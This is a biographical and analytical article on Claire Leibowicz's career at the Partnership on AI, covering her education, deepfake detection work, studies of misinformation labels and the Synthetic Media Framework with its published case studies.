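# Claire Leibowicz: Education, Career and Work at the Partnership on AI

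## Education and first years at the Partnership on AI, to 2019

Claire Leibowicz is a specialist in AI governance who has worked at the Partnership on AI (PAI) since it first hired staff. PAI is a nonprofit through which companies, civil society groups, universities and media organizations write shared guidance on artificial intelligence. She built its program on AI and media and led the writing of its Synthetic Media Framework, the 2023 guidelines for those who build, create or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video. By spring 2026 her title was Director of AI, Trust, and Society, though many online biographies, including the Oxford Internet Institute's *Claire Leibowicz*, still give her earlier title, Head of AI and Media Integrity. Her work matters largely because PAI brought journalists and human rights groups into discussions of fake video years before most people had heard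 of generative AI. That early start also makes her career a good case for studying what voluntary rules can and cannot get AI companies to do.

### What the Partnership on AI is

The technology companies Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched PAI on September 28, 2016 (Parloff, 2016). Google's AI laboratory DeepMind also took part, and DeepMind (2016) named Yann LeCun, Francesca Rossi, Eric Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, all from the companies, among the founders. The first announcement did not include Apple, but by May 2017 the research institute Data & Society (2017), which was then joining as a partner, listed it as a founder.

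In 2017 six directors from outside industry joined the board of the Partnership on AI (PAI). PAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it became a "multi-stakeholder organization" with that change. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society, researchers and others agree on norms, usually without legal force. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of board members from companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*, and Google and DeepMind share a single seat. The directors approve the overall strategy and oversee the organization, but they do not decide individual projects' conclusions. This rule is meant to keep the founding companies from blocking findings that hurt their profits.

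The six companies funded the Partnership on AI (PAI) at its start with multi-year grants. Foundations have since contributed too, and an older PAI funding list includes the MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations. PAI treats its main corporate income as general support that donors cannot earmark, so no company can buy a particular program. This rule does less to prevent milder influence, since PAI depends partly on yearly contributions from companies and so has a reason to keep them as members.

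Any organization can apply to become a partner, subject to the board's approval, and companies that join make an annual contribution. Partners sit in working groups and contribute to best practices, and a small staff turns their contributions into guidance. PAI makes the final decisions, and its partners contribute "but never individually dictate". PAI publishes recommendations and tries to persuade organizations to adopt them, but it has no legal power over those that ignore them.

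In March 2024, TechCrunch's *Women in AI* interview with Leibowicz described the Partnership on AI (PAI) as an "industry group" backed by Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others. PAI rejects a similar label on its *About Us* page: "We are not a trade group or advocacy organization." It also says it does not lobby, though it wants to inform policymakers. TechCrunch's term fits PAI's origins and much of its funding better than it fits the membership. An older version of PAI's website listed 100 partners: 20 companies, 61 nonprofits and 19 academic institutions.

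Synthetic media and disclosure are also recurring subjects in Leibowicz's career. Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. They include deepfakes, which deceptively show a person doing or saying something they never did, as well as harmless uses such as film effects. Disclosure means telling people that AI made or changed a piece of content. It can be direct, such as a visible label, or indirect, such as a watermark (a hidden signal in the image or sound) or metadata (information about the content's origin attached to the file).

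### Harvard and Oxford

Before Leibowicz worked on AI, her main research interest was how adolescents make judgments about trust online, especially on social networks. Digitally Connected's *Claire Leibowicz*, a profile on the website of a symposium on children and digital media, introduced her as a Harvard sophomore in psychology and economics and a research assistant at Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet and society. The center held the symposium with UNICEF in April 2014, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Digitally Connected*.

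Part of her job was with the center's Digital Problem-Solving Initiative, which put students, faculty and staff into teams to work on problems around the university. Her posts for its blog, archived by Harvard as *All posts by cleibowicz*, follow seven teams through the fall of 2014. One team, led by Harvard's chief technical officer Jim Waldo, used records from five online courses to study whether researchers can anonymize data without distorting it. By December the team had measured the problem but had no statistical fix. The posts describe other people's projects, so they are better evidence of the people and work around Leibowicz than of her own research.

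Ten years later, Leibowicz told TechCrunch that she had come to AI from an interest in human behavior, including how people choose whom to trust, what sets groups against each other, and why people believe some things and not others. She started with cognitive science and soon found that technology was changing the answers to these questions. AI also interested her as a metaphor for human intelligence. In computer science courses she met Waldo and Barbara Grosz, a pioneer of natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language). Both wanted to include students from other subjects because they thought the social effects of technology were too broad to leave to engineers.

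The 2014 profile supports the account Leibowicz gave of her beginnings a decade later, since it shows her studying trust online while her second subject was still economics. She later switched to computer science. According to Gray Area's *Claire Leibowicz*, she graduated magna cum laude with a bachelor's degree in psychology and computer science and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the American honor society. She told TechCrunch that the most technical settings in AI were often also the most male, and that her technical training made her more confident and effective in them.

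In October 2016 she began a one-year MSc in the Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute. She was a member of Balliol College and held a Clarendon scholarship for graduate students. For her thesis, an ethnography of smartphone photography in museums, she studied how digital technologies influence people's understanding of what they see around them. That question leads naturally to the study of faked images, and her Oxford doctorate, which she began in 2021, builds on the thesis.

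She kept up her interest in the science of the mind after Oxford. The program of the Social & Affective Neuroscience Society's *Annual Meeting 2018* (2018), held in Brooklyn that May, lists her among the winners of its poster awards, which went to the six highest-rated poster abstracts. Her published biographies mention no job before PAI except the assistantship at the Berkman Center.

### Joining PAI

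Leibowicz most likely joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) in late 2017 or 2018, though accounts of the date differ. According to an older PAI staff page, she had been there "since the organization's inception", and later biographies repeat the phrase. Taken literally, that would be September 2016, just before she started a full year of study in England. In the 2024 interview, she said that she had joined six years earlier as PAI's second staff member, which gives a date of about 2018. The two accounts are consistent if "inception" means the time when PAI began to hire. Her first job title does not appear in her biographies.

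A 2023 speaker's biography from the Copyright Society says that before Leibowicz turned to media, she developed and led all of PAI's program areas, including AI safety, the future of work, collaboration between humans and AI, and fairness, transparency and accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Claire Leibowicz* says she launched the work on safety, collaboration and fairness, but does not mention the future of work. Speakers and contributors usually supply such biographies themselves, so the two do not count as independent sources. Still, such a broad role is easy to believe, because she was half of the staff when she arrived.

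The Partnership on AI's *Research, Publications & Initiatives* gives an idea of what these areas produced:

| Area | What PAI published |
|---|---|
| Fairness | A report on serious shortcomings of the risk assessment tools that US criminal courts use, with ten requirements for jurisdictions to weigh before adopting them |
| Future of work | Case studies of how AI affected labor and productivity in different places and applications |
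| AI safety | SafeLife, a public test environment that measures whether a trained AI agent can operate without causing side effects |
| Human–AI collaboration | A framework with case studies, and a review of research on trust |

The last row covers the 2019 work on collaboration between people and AI systems. The framework helps users think through the main features of a technology that works alongside people, and the case studies show real applications of it. The review combines research from several disciplines on AI, humans and trust, and includes a bibliography of 78 articles sorted by theme. Trust had been Leibowicz's subject since college, and this was her program area, but PAI's list gives no individual authors for either document, and how much of them she wrote is unknown.

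### The essay on publishing high-stakes research

Leibowicz's own voice is clearer in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019), an essay that PAI published on April 2, 2019. The essay addressed a question that OpenAI had just raised with GPT-2, a language model that could compose fairly human-like text by predicting the next word in a document. OpenAI published a research paper on the model but withheld the trained weights, the numbers others would need to run it. The decision was controversial because AI researchers had long valued openness, and PAI's founding tenets include a commitment to it. According to Lawfare, some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

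In early March PAI and OpenAI hosted a dinner where the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish invented breakthroughs, each with a paper, code, training data and a finished model. The breakthroughs included a system for generating video, another that found software vulnerabilities automatically, and models that could converse and understand what they read. A PAI working group on the social influences of AI ran the same exercise at one of its meetings.

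The essay is mainly about what review before publication could achieve, and it leaves the question in its title unanswered. The likely benefit is modest. If one laboratory withholds a result, others are probably close to reaching it too, so withholding it may delay its spread by a few months or years. Several guests doubted that a large project would stay secret even that long, given the risk of leaks. A review panel should therefore think less about whether to suppress a result and more about what anyone would do with the delay.

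Leibowicz and colleagues borrow the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor first and allows time for a repair before going public. (This is unrelated to disclosure in the sense of labeling AI content.) They concede that the analogy is inexact, because only a small minority of security bugs are as "widespread and structural" as the arrival of synthetic video. No single company can repair the public's ability to tell real footage from fake the way a vendor can patch a program. That leaves the essay with the practical questions of how much warning defenders would need and whether a few central organizations could put defenses in place if they got it.

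Delaying publication is also a remedy that comes late in a project. The essay recommends that laboratories run an ordinary risk assessment, covering how likely and how serious misuse would be, who would have the resources for it, and what good uses would be lost by waiting. Many of the guests thought the best time for this was the design stage, when a team can still change or drop the project. A team is worse off if it finishes expensive work and then refuses to publish it.

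The organizers surveyed the guests after the dinner, and the essay reports the views of 20 AI researchers, a sample it calls "unscientific". The researchers split into three camps. One thought openness was still the best rule in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricts publication, it should have common rules rather than leave each organization to design its own.

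This is thin evidence about the whole field, because it comes from twenty people at a dinner that OpenAI co-hosted soon after the decision under discussion. PAI also had an interest in the result, since common rules require someone to bring the parties together and PAI was set up to do that. Still, it is believable that researchers wanted a common rule even though they could not agree on what it should be.

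OpenAI went on to release GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019 it published a larger version, with 345 million parameters, and announced that it would share two bigger ones with a limited set of partners working on countermeasures to misuse. This resembled the essay's idea of using a delay to work on defenses, though nothing shows that the essay influenced the plan. Lawfare cited PAI's event as an example of how OpenAI's decision had affected other organizations.

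The essay listed Leibowicz as the contact for anyone who wanted to join the work, and suggested that a longer document on possible practices might follow. PAI set up a project on publication norms and later issued a white paper with six recommendations, which it introduced in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. By then the comparison also included biosecurity, another field whose researchers routinely handle potentially harmful information and have norms for publishing it.

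## Building the AI and Media Integrity program, 2019–2022

PAI was already bringing people together to address fake video when Leibowicz and her co-authors wrote their 2019 essay. In 2018 it had formed an Expert Group on AI and the media, co-chaired by Facebook and WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people use video to defend human rights. In September 2019 PAI announced a successor with more formal duties, the Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity. Its members would oversee specific projects, and PAI hoped they would also commit money, information and expertise.

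The founding members were the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times, Facebook, Microsoft, WITNESS, First Draft (a nonprofit that worked against misinformation) and XPRIZE (a foundation that runs prize competitions). Amazon had joined by that December, when Leibowicz (2019) described the committee's work in PAI's *On AI & Media Integrity*. Adobe appears in a 2021 PAI list. PAI had also promised members from universities, but neither list includes one.

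Leibowicz oversaw the committee and launched the AI and Media Integrity program that it advised. By April 2020, WITNESS was calling her PAI's "programmatic lead in this area". According to a 2021 biography from the USC Shoah Foundation, the program had expanded beyond synthetic media to include responses to misinformation, recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see online) and AI's role in sustaining local news.

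### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The committee's first job was to oversee the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest to build software that spots deepfakes. Facebook (now Meta), which funded the contest, announced it on September 5, 2019, with PAI, Microsoft and academics from eight universities. The company's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) explains how it worked. Facebook hired more than 3,500 actors, altered videos of them with several deepfake methods, and gave entrants about 115,000 clips for training their models. Entrants could follow their progress on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking and $1 million in prizes depended on 10,000 other videos they never saw, some of them from the internet.

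By the end of March 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models. The best model on the public test data classified 82.56% of the videos correctly. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public data and classified only 65.18% of the hidden videos correctly. The models had learned to recognize the kinds of fakes in Facebook's collection but were much less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

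The committee helped shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the rules on who could use the finished models. PAI had said that this oversight would be independent, but Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon both backed the contest and sat on the committee. WITNESS (2020) disclosed that the committee was formed too late to have a say in how the dataset was built. WITNESS wanted detectors that worked on the videos people see outside the United States and Europe, which are often only partly fake and have lost quality as they pass from one social network to another. Having no say in the dataset was a serious gap, because a detector's success on such videos depends heavily on the examples it learns from.

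PAI published its lessons from the contest on March 12, 2020, three months before the results came out. The post introducing them, *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Leibowicz, 2020), set out the conflicting aims of giving journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups more access to detection tools and keeping those tools from people who make malicious fakes.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) gives the main recommendations:

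- Organizers should bring in outside groups early, while they can still influence the dataset, and should budget time for it.
- Scoring should reflect how rare fakes are among real videos.
- Some of the prize money should reward tools that non-specialists can use and understand.
- Researchers should attack the detectors themselves to find weaknesses before forgers do.

The report also warned that detection solves only part of the problem. A 2019 video that made the US politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk was real footage slowed down, and a false caption can make an untouched video misleading. Automated detectors are therefore most useful for flagging items for people to check.

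The committee proposed releasing the winning models in stages. Researchers would publish their papers at once, and trusted organizations would get an immediate license to use the code, but everyone else would wait six months to a year for it. This schedule applied the 2019 essay's idea that a delay is only worth having if defenders use it. Facebook's announcement of the results describes a less cautious plan and mentions no waiting period. Three universities tried to fool the winning models before their release, and Facebook was helping the winners publish their code.

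In May 2020 PAI held workshops on detection tools with about 40 people from journalism, fact-checking, human rights, technology and media forensics. In *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz (2020) reported that many of the participants' needs had little to do with better deepfake detectors. Fact-checkers badly wanted a reverse video search to check whether a clip had appeared before in another setting. Some participants said that many journalists did not see checking footage as their job. The participants also wanted explanations they could use, since an editor who knows only the probability that software has altered a clip cannot tell whether the clip is misleading.

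The same post warned that detectors could be less accurate for some groups of people, and this problem has persisted. At NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, 158 researchers from 20 countries competed on fairness in deepfake detection. EINPresswire's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), a press release on the results, reports that detectors misclassified darker-skinned faces more often than lighter-skinned ones. Another version of the release, AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?*, attributes the winning entry's success to careful choice of data and good system design, not to explicit fairness constraints. That fits the committee's 2020 argument about datasets.

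### The detection dilemma

One expert at the 2020 workshops thought that a forger with unlimited access to a detector would need only a day to build a generator that fools it. Leibowicz, Sean McGregor (XPRIZE and the chip company Syntiant) and Aviv Ovadya (Thoughtful Technology Project) examined this problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), which they presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The dilemma is that making a detector easier to use also makes it easier to evade. They developed the paper with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, machine learning research and human rights work, who attended three one-hour workshops and then had three weeks to comment on a draft.

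The paper is about detectors that look for artifacts, the visual or statistical flaws that generation software leaves in a fake. There are other ways to expose a fake, such as finding the original footage or proving that a politician shown in a video was abroad that day. Artifact detectors matter for the dilemma because a forger can test a fake against them and adjust it.

Leibowicz and her co-authors begin with the settings where people use detectors. These range from a few leading experts examining a single video that could change millions of lives to a website where anyone can upload a clip. Forgers learn more about a detector as its use widens, and a platform that scans every upload may run it billions of times.

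Next they sort the forgers by skill, using invented characters as examples. Nation-state Nancy runs a secret military team that can do original research. Propagandist Paul makes political videos with consumer apps, and Bully Bob fakes clips of his schoolmates. Two other characters help them without meaning harm. Researcher Roberta publishes ways to beat detectors because she thinks openness improves security, and Open Ophelia, a student, wants to build Roberta's code into free video software, which would let Paul and Bob use a technique that neither could have invented.

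The third step is to ask how much of a detector its owner exposes. The paper distinguishes five levels:

| Exposure | What outsiders can get | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Public trained model | The complete working detector | Determined forgers can remove the flaws it looks for, and researchers can train better generators against it |
| Open queries | Verdicts on as many files as they like | Determined forgers eventually find a version that passes |
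| Public untrained model | The design, without the trained weights | Only highly skilled teams with data and computing power can rebuild it |
| Controlled access | A limited number of verdicts, for approved users | Trusted groups can share results at little cost, but someone may steal a password |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even knowledge that it exists | Forgers cannot study it, but it still misses kinds of fakes it never trained on |

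High accuracy is not enough to protect a detector that anyone can query. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of fakes. A forger can make many copies of one video, each with tiny changes that viewers cannot see, and submit them until one passes. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, the forger needs 1,000 copies on average, which a computer can produce easily. Copies of the same video are not independent, so the true number could be much higher or lower, but being able to keep trying still gives the forger an advantage.

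Secrecy has limits too. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the model that ranked first on Facebook's own data fell to 905th place, with about 57% accuracy, on hidden videos that nobody had designed to beat it. Detectors also raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has a million real videos for every fake, and a detector classifies both real and fake videos correctly 99.9% of the time. It would flag about 1,000 real videos for each fake it caught. A platform could use such a detector to choose videos for human review, but could hardly use it to label videos automatically.

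Forgers can also learn from each use of a detector. If a platform immediately removes or labels a video, its maker learns that the detector caught it. A delayed response reveals less, and privately counting the fakes in circulation reveals nothing. The paper therefore advises using the best detectors sparingly.

The paper proposes a chain of trust for access to detectors. A small number of trusted organizations would share the most powerful ones. Civil society "hubs", such as First Draft, would get weaker versions, with monitoring and a cap on queries. Each hub would vet the journalists and activists in its network and give them access, training and funding. Hubs would have an incentive to share access widely, so that they did not become gatekeepers, but they could lose their own access if they vetted people carelessly. If a video looked dangerous enough, a hub could pass it up the chain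 to a better detector. The paper also suggests specialist forensic services for newsrooms that cannot afford their own experts.

This would probably stop Paul and Bob more often than Nancy, who could steal a reporter's password. It is still a sensible compromise, because most forgers depend on tools that other people make. Its weak point is the choice of the hubs. Leibowicz and colleagues leave it to future work to determine who should get access, what kind they should get, and how to choose them. They doubt that governments could enforce limits on sharing, because earlier attempts to restrict strong encryption software failed. They also admit that poorer countries, with fewer organizations able to vet users, might be left with little access. WITNESS had raised the same worry about the Challenge.

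In the 2020 workshop post, Leibowicz and colleagues proposed that a neutral body "such as PAI" could help decide who gets access to the detectors. PAI had contacts in all the groups involved, but some of its corporate members owned the detectors, and the other groups would have had to trust PAI to stand up to those members.

The paper's other proposal is for companies that make synthetic media tools to build signals into whatever the tools produce, and for app stores to require this. This avoids some of the difficulty, because a hidden mark that a developer added on purpose is much easier to find than an accidental flaw. It would catch many people who use consumer apps, but it would not stop Nancy, who can build her own tools.

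### How people reacted to labels

While the program worked on detection, Leibowicz also studied how people responded to the labels that platforms put on misleading posts. She worked with Claire Wardle of First Draft and Emily Saltz, a PAI colleague she would work with again years later. In *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms*, Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle (2020) wanted to see how people reacted to labels in their own feeds, because many earlier experiments had shown them headlines in artificial settings.

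The researchers interviewed 15 Americans for an hour each. All used at least one news source with a poor record for accuracy, and eight were Republicans. The interviewers showed them a doctored photo of a shark on a flooded highway with three kinds of label: a user's tag on Reddit, a Twitter notice reading "Manipulated Media", and an Instagram warning that covered the picture. Another 23 people, with a more even political balance, kept diaries for 11 days. They saved screenshots of images and videos that provoked a strong reaction or carried a label, and explained their reactions on video. The diaries contained 121 entries, 14 of them with labels.

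Eight of the 15 interviewees thought platforms had a duty to mark false content, while seven found labels judgmental or paternalistic. Some of them were particularly annoyed by Instagram's warning, which covers the content, and called it censorship. One woman had shared a false picture to show her friends why they should check facts, but Facebook labeled her post anyway. She deleted it and trusted the labels less afterward. Her experience supports the researchers' view that the post around an image is often what makes it misleading, and software that examines only the image cannot judge that.

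The diaries also showed that the tactics people considered most harmful were not the problems they met most often. When asked which tactics did the most harm, 13 of the 23 participants named misleading cropping and nine named photo editing or deepfakes. In their own feeds, they most often saw real images in a false context and accurate material that others dismissed as fake.

The study is good evidence of why people said they disliked labels, but it cannot show how common those reasons were. It also did not test whether labels changed anyone's beliefs. Saltz and colleagues still suggested that defensive reactions, in which a correction strengthens a false belief, "may be common in practice". That claim goes further than their evidence, as they partly acknowledged when they called the sample too small to measure the effect.

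They then ran a survey to see how widely people held these attitudes. The political scientist Soubhik Barari joined the team, and the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published the results as *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* (Saltz, Barari et al., 2021). The team registered its hypotheses in advance and surveyed 1,207 Americans online in March 2021. The sample matched the US population on gender, age and income, but it came from a commercial panel whose members chose to take part.

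Forty-nine percent of respondents had seen credibility labels since the November 2020 election. About 40% wrongly believed that platforms checked most or all content, and another 17.5% were unsure. Support for labeling, removing or demoting posts differed between Democrats and Republicans by roughly one standard deviation, a large gap. When labels seemed wrong, 59% of strong Republicans and 43% of strong Democrats blamed biased judgment.

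Party explained only part of the support for platforms' actions. People who trusted public institutions, such as universities, the news media and elected officials, were more likely to support these actions, and this link was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. Trust correlated only weakly with being a Democrat (0.14), so it was not simply a stand-in for party. People who had seen labels they thought appropriate were also more supportive. Saltz, Barari and colleagues recommended that platforms explain their decisions, reduce mistaken labels and accept outside oversight. They warned that these findings were correlations, so good experiences may make people like labels, or people who already like labels may judge their experiences more kindly.

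Both studies describe platforms during the pandemic and after a bitter election, and neither measured whether labels worked. PAI paid for the survey and received part of its funding from companies that run the platforms, but the results were not flattering to those companies, and the researchers made their data public. The useful lesson for PAI's later guidance on disclosure was that an accurate label can still fail because readers distrust whoever applied it.

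### Tablet, Oxford and Bellagio

In 2021 Leibowicz was also a journalism fellow at Tablet, an American magazine of Jewish news and culture. In her article "Preparing for a World of Holocaust Deepfakes," she asked what people who fight misinformation on social media could learn from the history of Holocaust denial and doctored media. Forgers can invent testimony, but deniers can also use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss real testimony as fake, a danger that detection tools only partly address.

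She took up the same question at a public panel that PAI organized with the USC Shoah Foundation. She co-hosted it with the foundation's director, Stephen Smith. The foundation's *Deepfakes and Holocaust Testimony* lists Sam Gregory of WITNESS, the Google scientist Chris Bregler and the Tablet writer Yair Rosenberg among the speakers.

That September she returned to the Oxford Internet Institute as a part-time doctoral student while continuing to run the program at PAI. Her research began with the broad question of what truth and authenticity mean in the digital era. She planned to study how smartphone cameras and AI tools for altering images and sound affect whether people believe what they see and whether an experience feels authentic to them. The second question goes beyond detecting altered media, since even an unaltered photo can change how a visitor experiences a museum, the setting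 of her master's thesis. The institute's Shirley Scholarship funds the work.

In July 2022 Leibowicz held a Rockefeller Foundation residency for scholars and practitioners in Bellagio, Italy. Her project, "From Collaboration to Change: Enabling Multistakeholder Work That Impacts AI Governance", examined the method behind all of PAI's work, which is cooperation among companies, civil society and others. She wanted to know how such cooperation could best secure AI's benefits and reduce its harms. She later pursued part of that question in an interview study on the governance of synthetic media. She had practical reasons to ask, because her committee had advised on a contest whose dataset it could not influence, and her proposals for sharing detectors depended on companies that were free to ignore them.

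## Writing the guidelines on synthetic media and testing them, 2023–2025

In 2021 Leibowicz and her co-authors urged companies to build signals into the synthetic media their tools produce. Her next large project, PAI's Synthetic Media Framework, included that proposal in a wider code that companies could sign. PAI began drafting the framework in January 2022, well before ChatGPT made generative AI a public concern, and finished it a year later.

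More than 50 organizations took part, including newsrooms, startups, social media companies and human rights groups. The Partnership on AI (PAI) says on the project's website, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, that it met every two weeks with the Steering Committee and with a separate working group, and that it also received public comments. Participants could argue for changes to the wording, but PAI, which calls itself the "primary arbiter," made the decisions. It deliberately limited the role of government officials in the drafting and planned to discuss the finished text with them afterward. Leibowicz later said that she led the effort.

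PAI released the framework on February 27, 2023, with ten supporters. PAI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists them as Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, the AI video startups Synthesia and D-ID, and the voice-cloning startup Respeecher.

None of the big technology companies that founded PAI signed at the launch. Meta and Microsoft joined in June, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023). Google had joined by late September, when Truepic (2023), which sells image authentication tools, announced that it was joining too. Code for Africa, Meedan, the child safety nonprofit Thorn and Stanford's AI institute HAI brought the total to 18, which does not include Amazon, Apple or IBM.

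### What the framework asks

The Partnership on AI's guidelines, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), contain 20 recommendations on realistic images, sound and video. They do not cover written text. Three recommendations apply to everyone, and the rest depend on an organization's role, though a social media company may have several roles.

| Role | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
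| Builders of tools and models | Explain what the tools can do and their risks; embed indirect disclosure in what they produce; publish rules for users and try to enforce them |
| Creators, from studios to hobbyists | Explain how they obtained consent; disclose synthetic elements, especially where knowing about them would change how people see the content |
| Newsrooms and broadcasters | Label synthetic content so clearly that no reasonable viewer could think it real; act quickly after spreading a harmful fake by mistake |
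| Platforms that host other people's content | Look for harmful synthetic media; label it, show it to fewer people or remove it; teach users what the rules allow |

The framework's consent rules are stricter for publishers than for creators. Creators should tell their audience how they got informed consent from the people they depict, unless the work has a reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive purpose. Newsrooms and broadcasters have no exception for satire, and should make sure that the people shown have agreed to the content's distribution, even if they had already agreed to its creation.

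Every group has some duty of disclosure. The main example of indirect disclosure is C2PA, an open standard for signed metadata that records where a file came from and how it changed. Distributors need to disclose other people's synthetic content only when they "confidently detect" it. Detectors did badly in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, so this duty is light unless builders have already marked the content, and PAI concedes that making marks durable is still an open research problem. Builders should also make fakes as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism", a condition that gives them an excuse to do less.

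The framework bans no technique, because the same technique can be used for satire or fraud. It distinguishes responsible uses from harmful ones by their purpose. An appendix lists 14 harms to prevent, including fraud, blackmail, harassment, the exploitation of children, sexual images made without consent, deceiving voters, manipulating markets, and inventing large numbers of people to fake public opinion. Its examples of responsible use are entertainment, art, satire, education and research.

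Much of the wording is vague. Builders should "take steps" or "make best efforts", and platforms should use "reasonable" methods, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a signer had failed to comply.

### The duty to publish a case

PAI does not audit or certify the signers, and it compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws. Its firmest request was that each signer publish a case study on how it had applied the recommendations to a real problem, and all 18 did so. Ten cases appeared in March 2024, along with an eleventh by PAI itself, and five more appeared in November 2024. Google, Meedan and Code for Africa supplied the last three, according to PAI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*.

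This duty makes a signer explain a decision in public, where journalists, campaigners and competitors can quote the explanation. Most voluntary codes require less. But signers chose their own subjects and how much to reveal, and PAI had to press them for detail. The duty also shrank, since the 2023 text called for a case every year but each supporter had published only one by mid-2025. PAI had planned to revise the framework every year too, but the version posted with the finished cases on its website still has the same 20 recommendations as in 2023.

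### Two broadcasters with the same problem

In the BBC and CBC cases, both broadcasters wanted to hide an interviewee's identity without hiding the person's emotions, but they made opposite decisions.

In 2022 the BBC commissioned a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members traditionally remain anonymous outside meetings. Blurring so many faces would have weakened the film, and the team worried that viewers associate blurred faces with wrongdoing. With the interviewees' consent, a graphics company replaced their faces with synthetic ones. The crew had to film all the key interviews on one day so that conditions matched, and one man's beard made his face harder to replace.

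The narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption reading "Faces have been digitally altered" appeared whenever an interviewee was on screen. In the Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the BBC judged the result a success, but it had not studied what viewers thought of the faces or whether they understood the notices.

CBC's story was about online romance fraud. One victim, a teacher in his early fifties, had lost tens of thousands of dollars and had not told his family or friends. (CBC altered some details for privacy.) Its producers found software that could turn footage of him into a virtual man of about the same age, with a different face and voice but the same tone and emotions. The Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI to conceal a news source's identity* (2024) gives the reasons why CBC's standards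 office refused:

- CBC did not know how the software company would use the original video.
- The invented face might happen to resemble a real person, or keep a combination of features that gave the teacher away.
- Even with a label, viewers would form an impression of his personality from a face that was not his.

CBC later ruled out AI-generated voices and likenesses for confidential sources altogether.

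Either decision is compatible with the framework, which asks for disclosure. The BBC provided it, and CBC would have. They differed over whether viewers would understand a notice, and neither had evidence. Researchers could settle part of this by showing some viewers a blurred interview and others a face-swapped one, then asking what they believed. CBC's worry about the software company is harder to address, because a caption would not protect someone whose identity had leaked. The BBC also saw some advantage in keeping such footage in-house, and has since made face swaps for another production itself.

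These cases are poor evidence that the framework changed anyone's conduct, because the BBC film aired on December 7, 2022, before the framework launched, and CBC decided under its own, stricter standards. They can still help newsrooms facing the same problem see how two others reasoned about it.

### Lessons from the first eleven cases

In *From Principles to Practices* (2024), Leibowicz and her PAI colleague Christian Cardona drew seven best practices from the first 11 cases. The first is that builders and creators, not only platforms, should moderate content. Synthesia, for example, checks videos when customers make them and has blocked misleading ones about sexual health and cryptocurrency. Another practice is that organizations should write down how they decide such borderline cases, though Leibowicz and Cardona doubt that voluntary commitments will get enough organizations to do this.

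They also want builders to add indirect disclosure so that platforms can recognize synthetic content. Bumble and TikTok both asked for this in their cases. The request was convenient for them because other companies would do the work, but it is technically sound.

Two of the practices are to support labels with public education and to disclose synthetic media in creative work without spoiling the work. Respeecher warned that labeling a character's voice as synthetic could break the audience's immersion. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* avoided this kind of problem by putting halos over people whose faces it had altered.

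The last two concern consent. When D-ID animated images of people killed in domestic violence, it asked their families for permission and let them help write the scripts. Leibowicz and Cardona recommend seeking consent even when the person depicted cannot give it. For satire, they advise weighing the subject's power and public role against the possible harm. They note that OpenAI's image generator blocked pictures of public figures such as Barack Obama, which prevents some deception but also some legitimate satire.

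The cases also exposed a gap in the framework, which did not define how much AI editing calls for a visible label. PAI returned to this question after the November 2024 cases. Its *Towards Responsible AI Content* separates "material" edits, such as making a person appear to say something they never said, from cosmetic ones such as color correction. The distinction depends on context, because changing the color of a politician's skin could matter a great deal. PAI therefore recommended giving people information about the origin of all media, whether or not AI was used, so that they could judge for themselves.

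### Regulating Reality

Leibowicz then studied the process she had been running, in research at Oxford on an idea she had developed during the Bellagio residency. She interviewed 23 people for an hour each and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Thirteen came from organizations that had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge or the framework: seven from industry, three from media and three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe.

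In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) found broad agreement that the central problem is misrepresentation, which doesn't require AI. A label that reports only the presence of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone should trust a picture. One interviewee suggested a label closer to a recipe, showing how people and software had made the content. Audiences mostly want to know whether something is true, but the people who design labels would rather not make that judgment.

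She also asked whether synthetic media did more harm than good. Ten people thought it did, and eight would not give a verdict. The paper reports four who saw a net benefit, but its breakdown by sector adds up to five, which brings the total to 23. Several interviewees observed that harmful uses arrive first because they can succeed with lower quality. A crude fake may be enough for a fraudster, but a medical chatbot has to be reliable.

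Leibowicz concludes that voluntary guidance can build agreement and test ideas before governments act, but that it cannot replace regulation. She also argues that cooperation depends on trust between participants and on honesty about what companies stand to gain.

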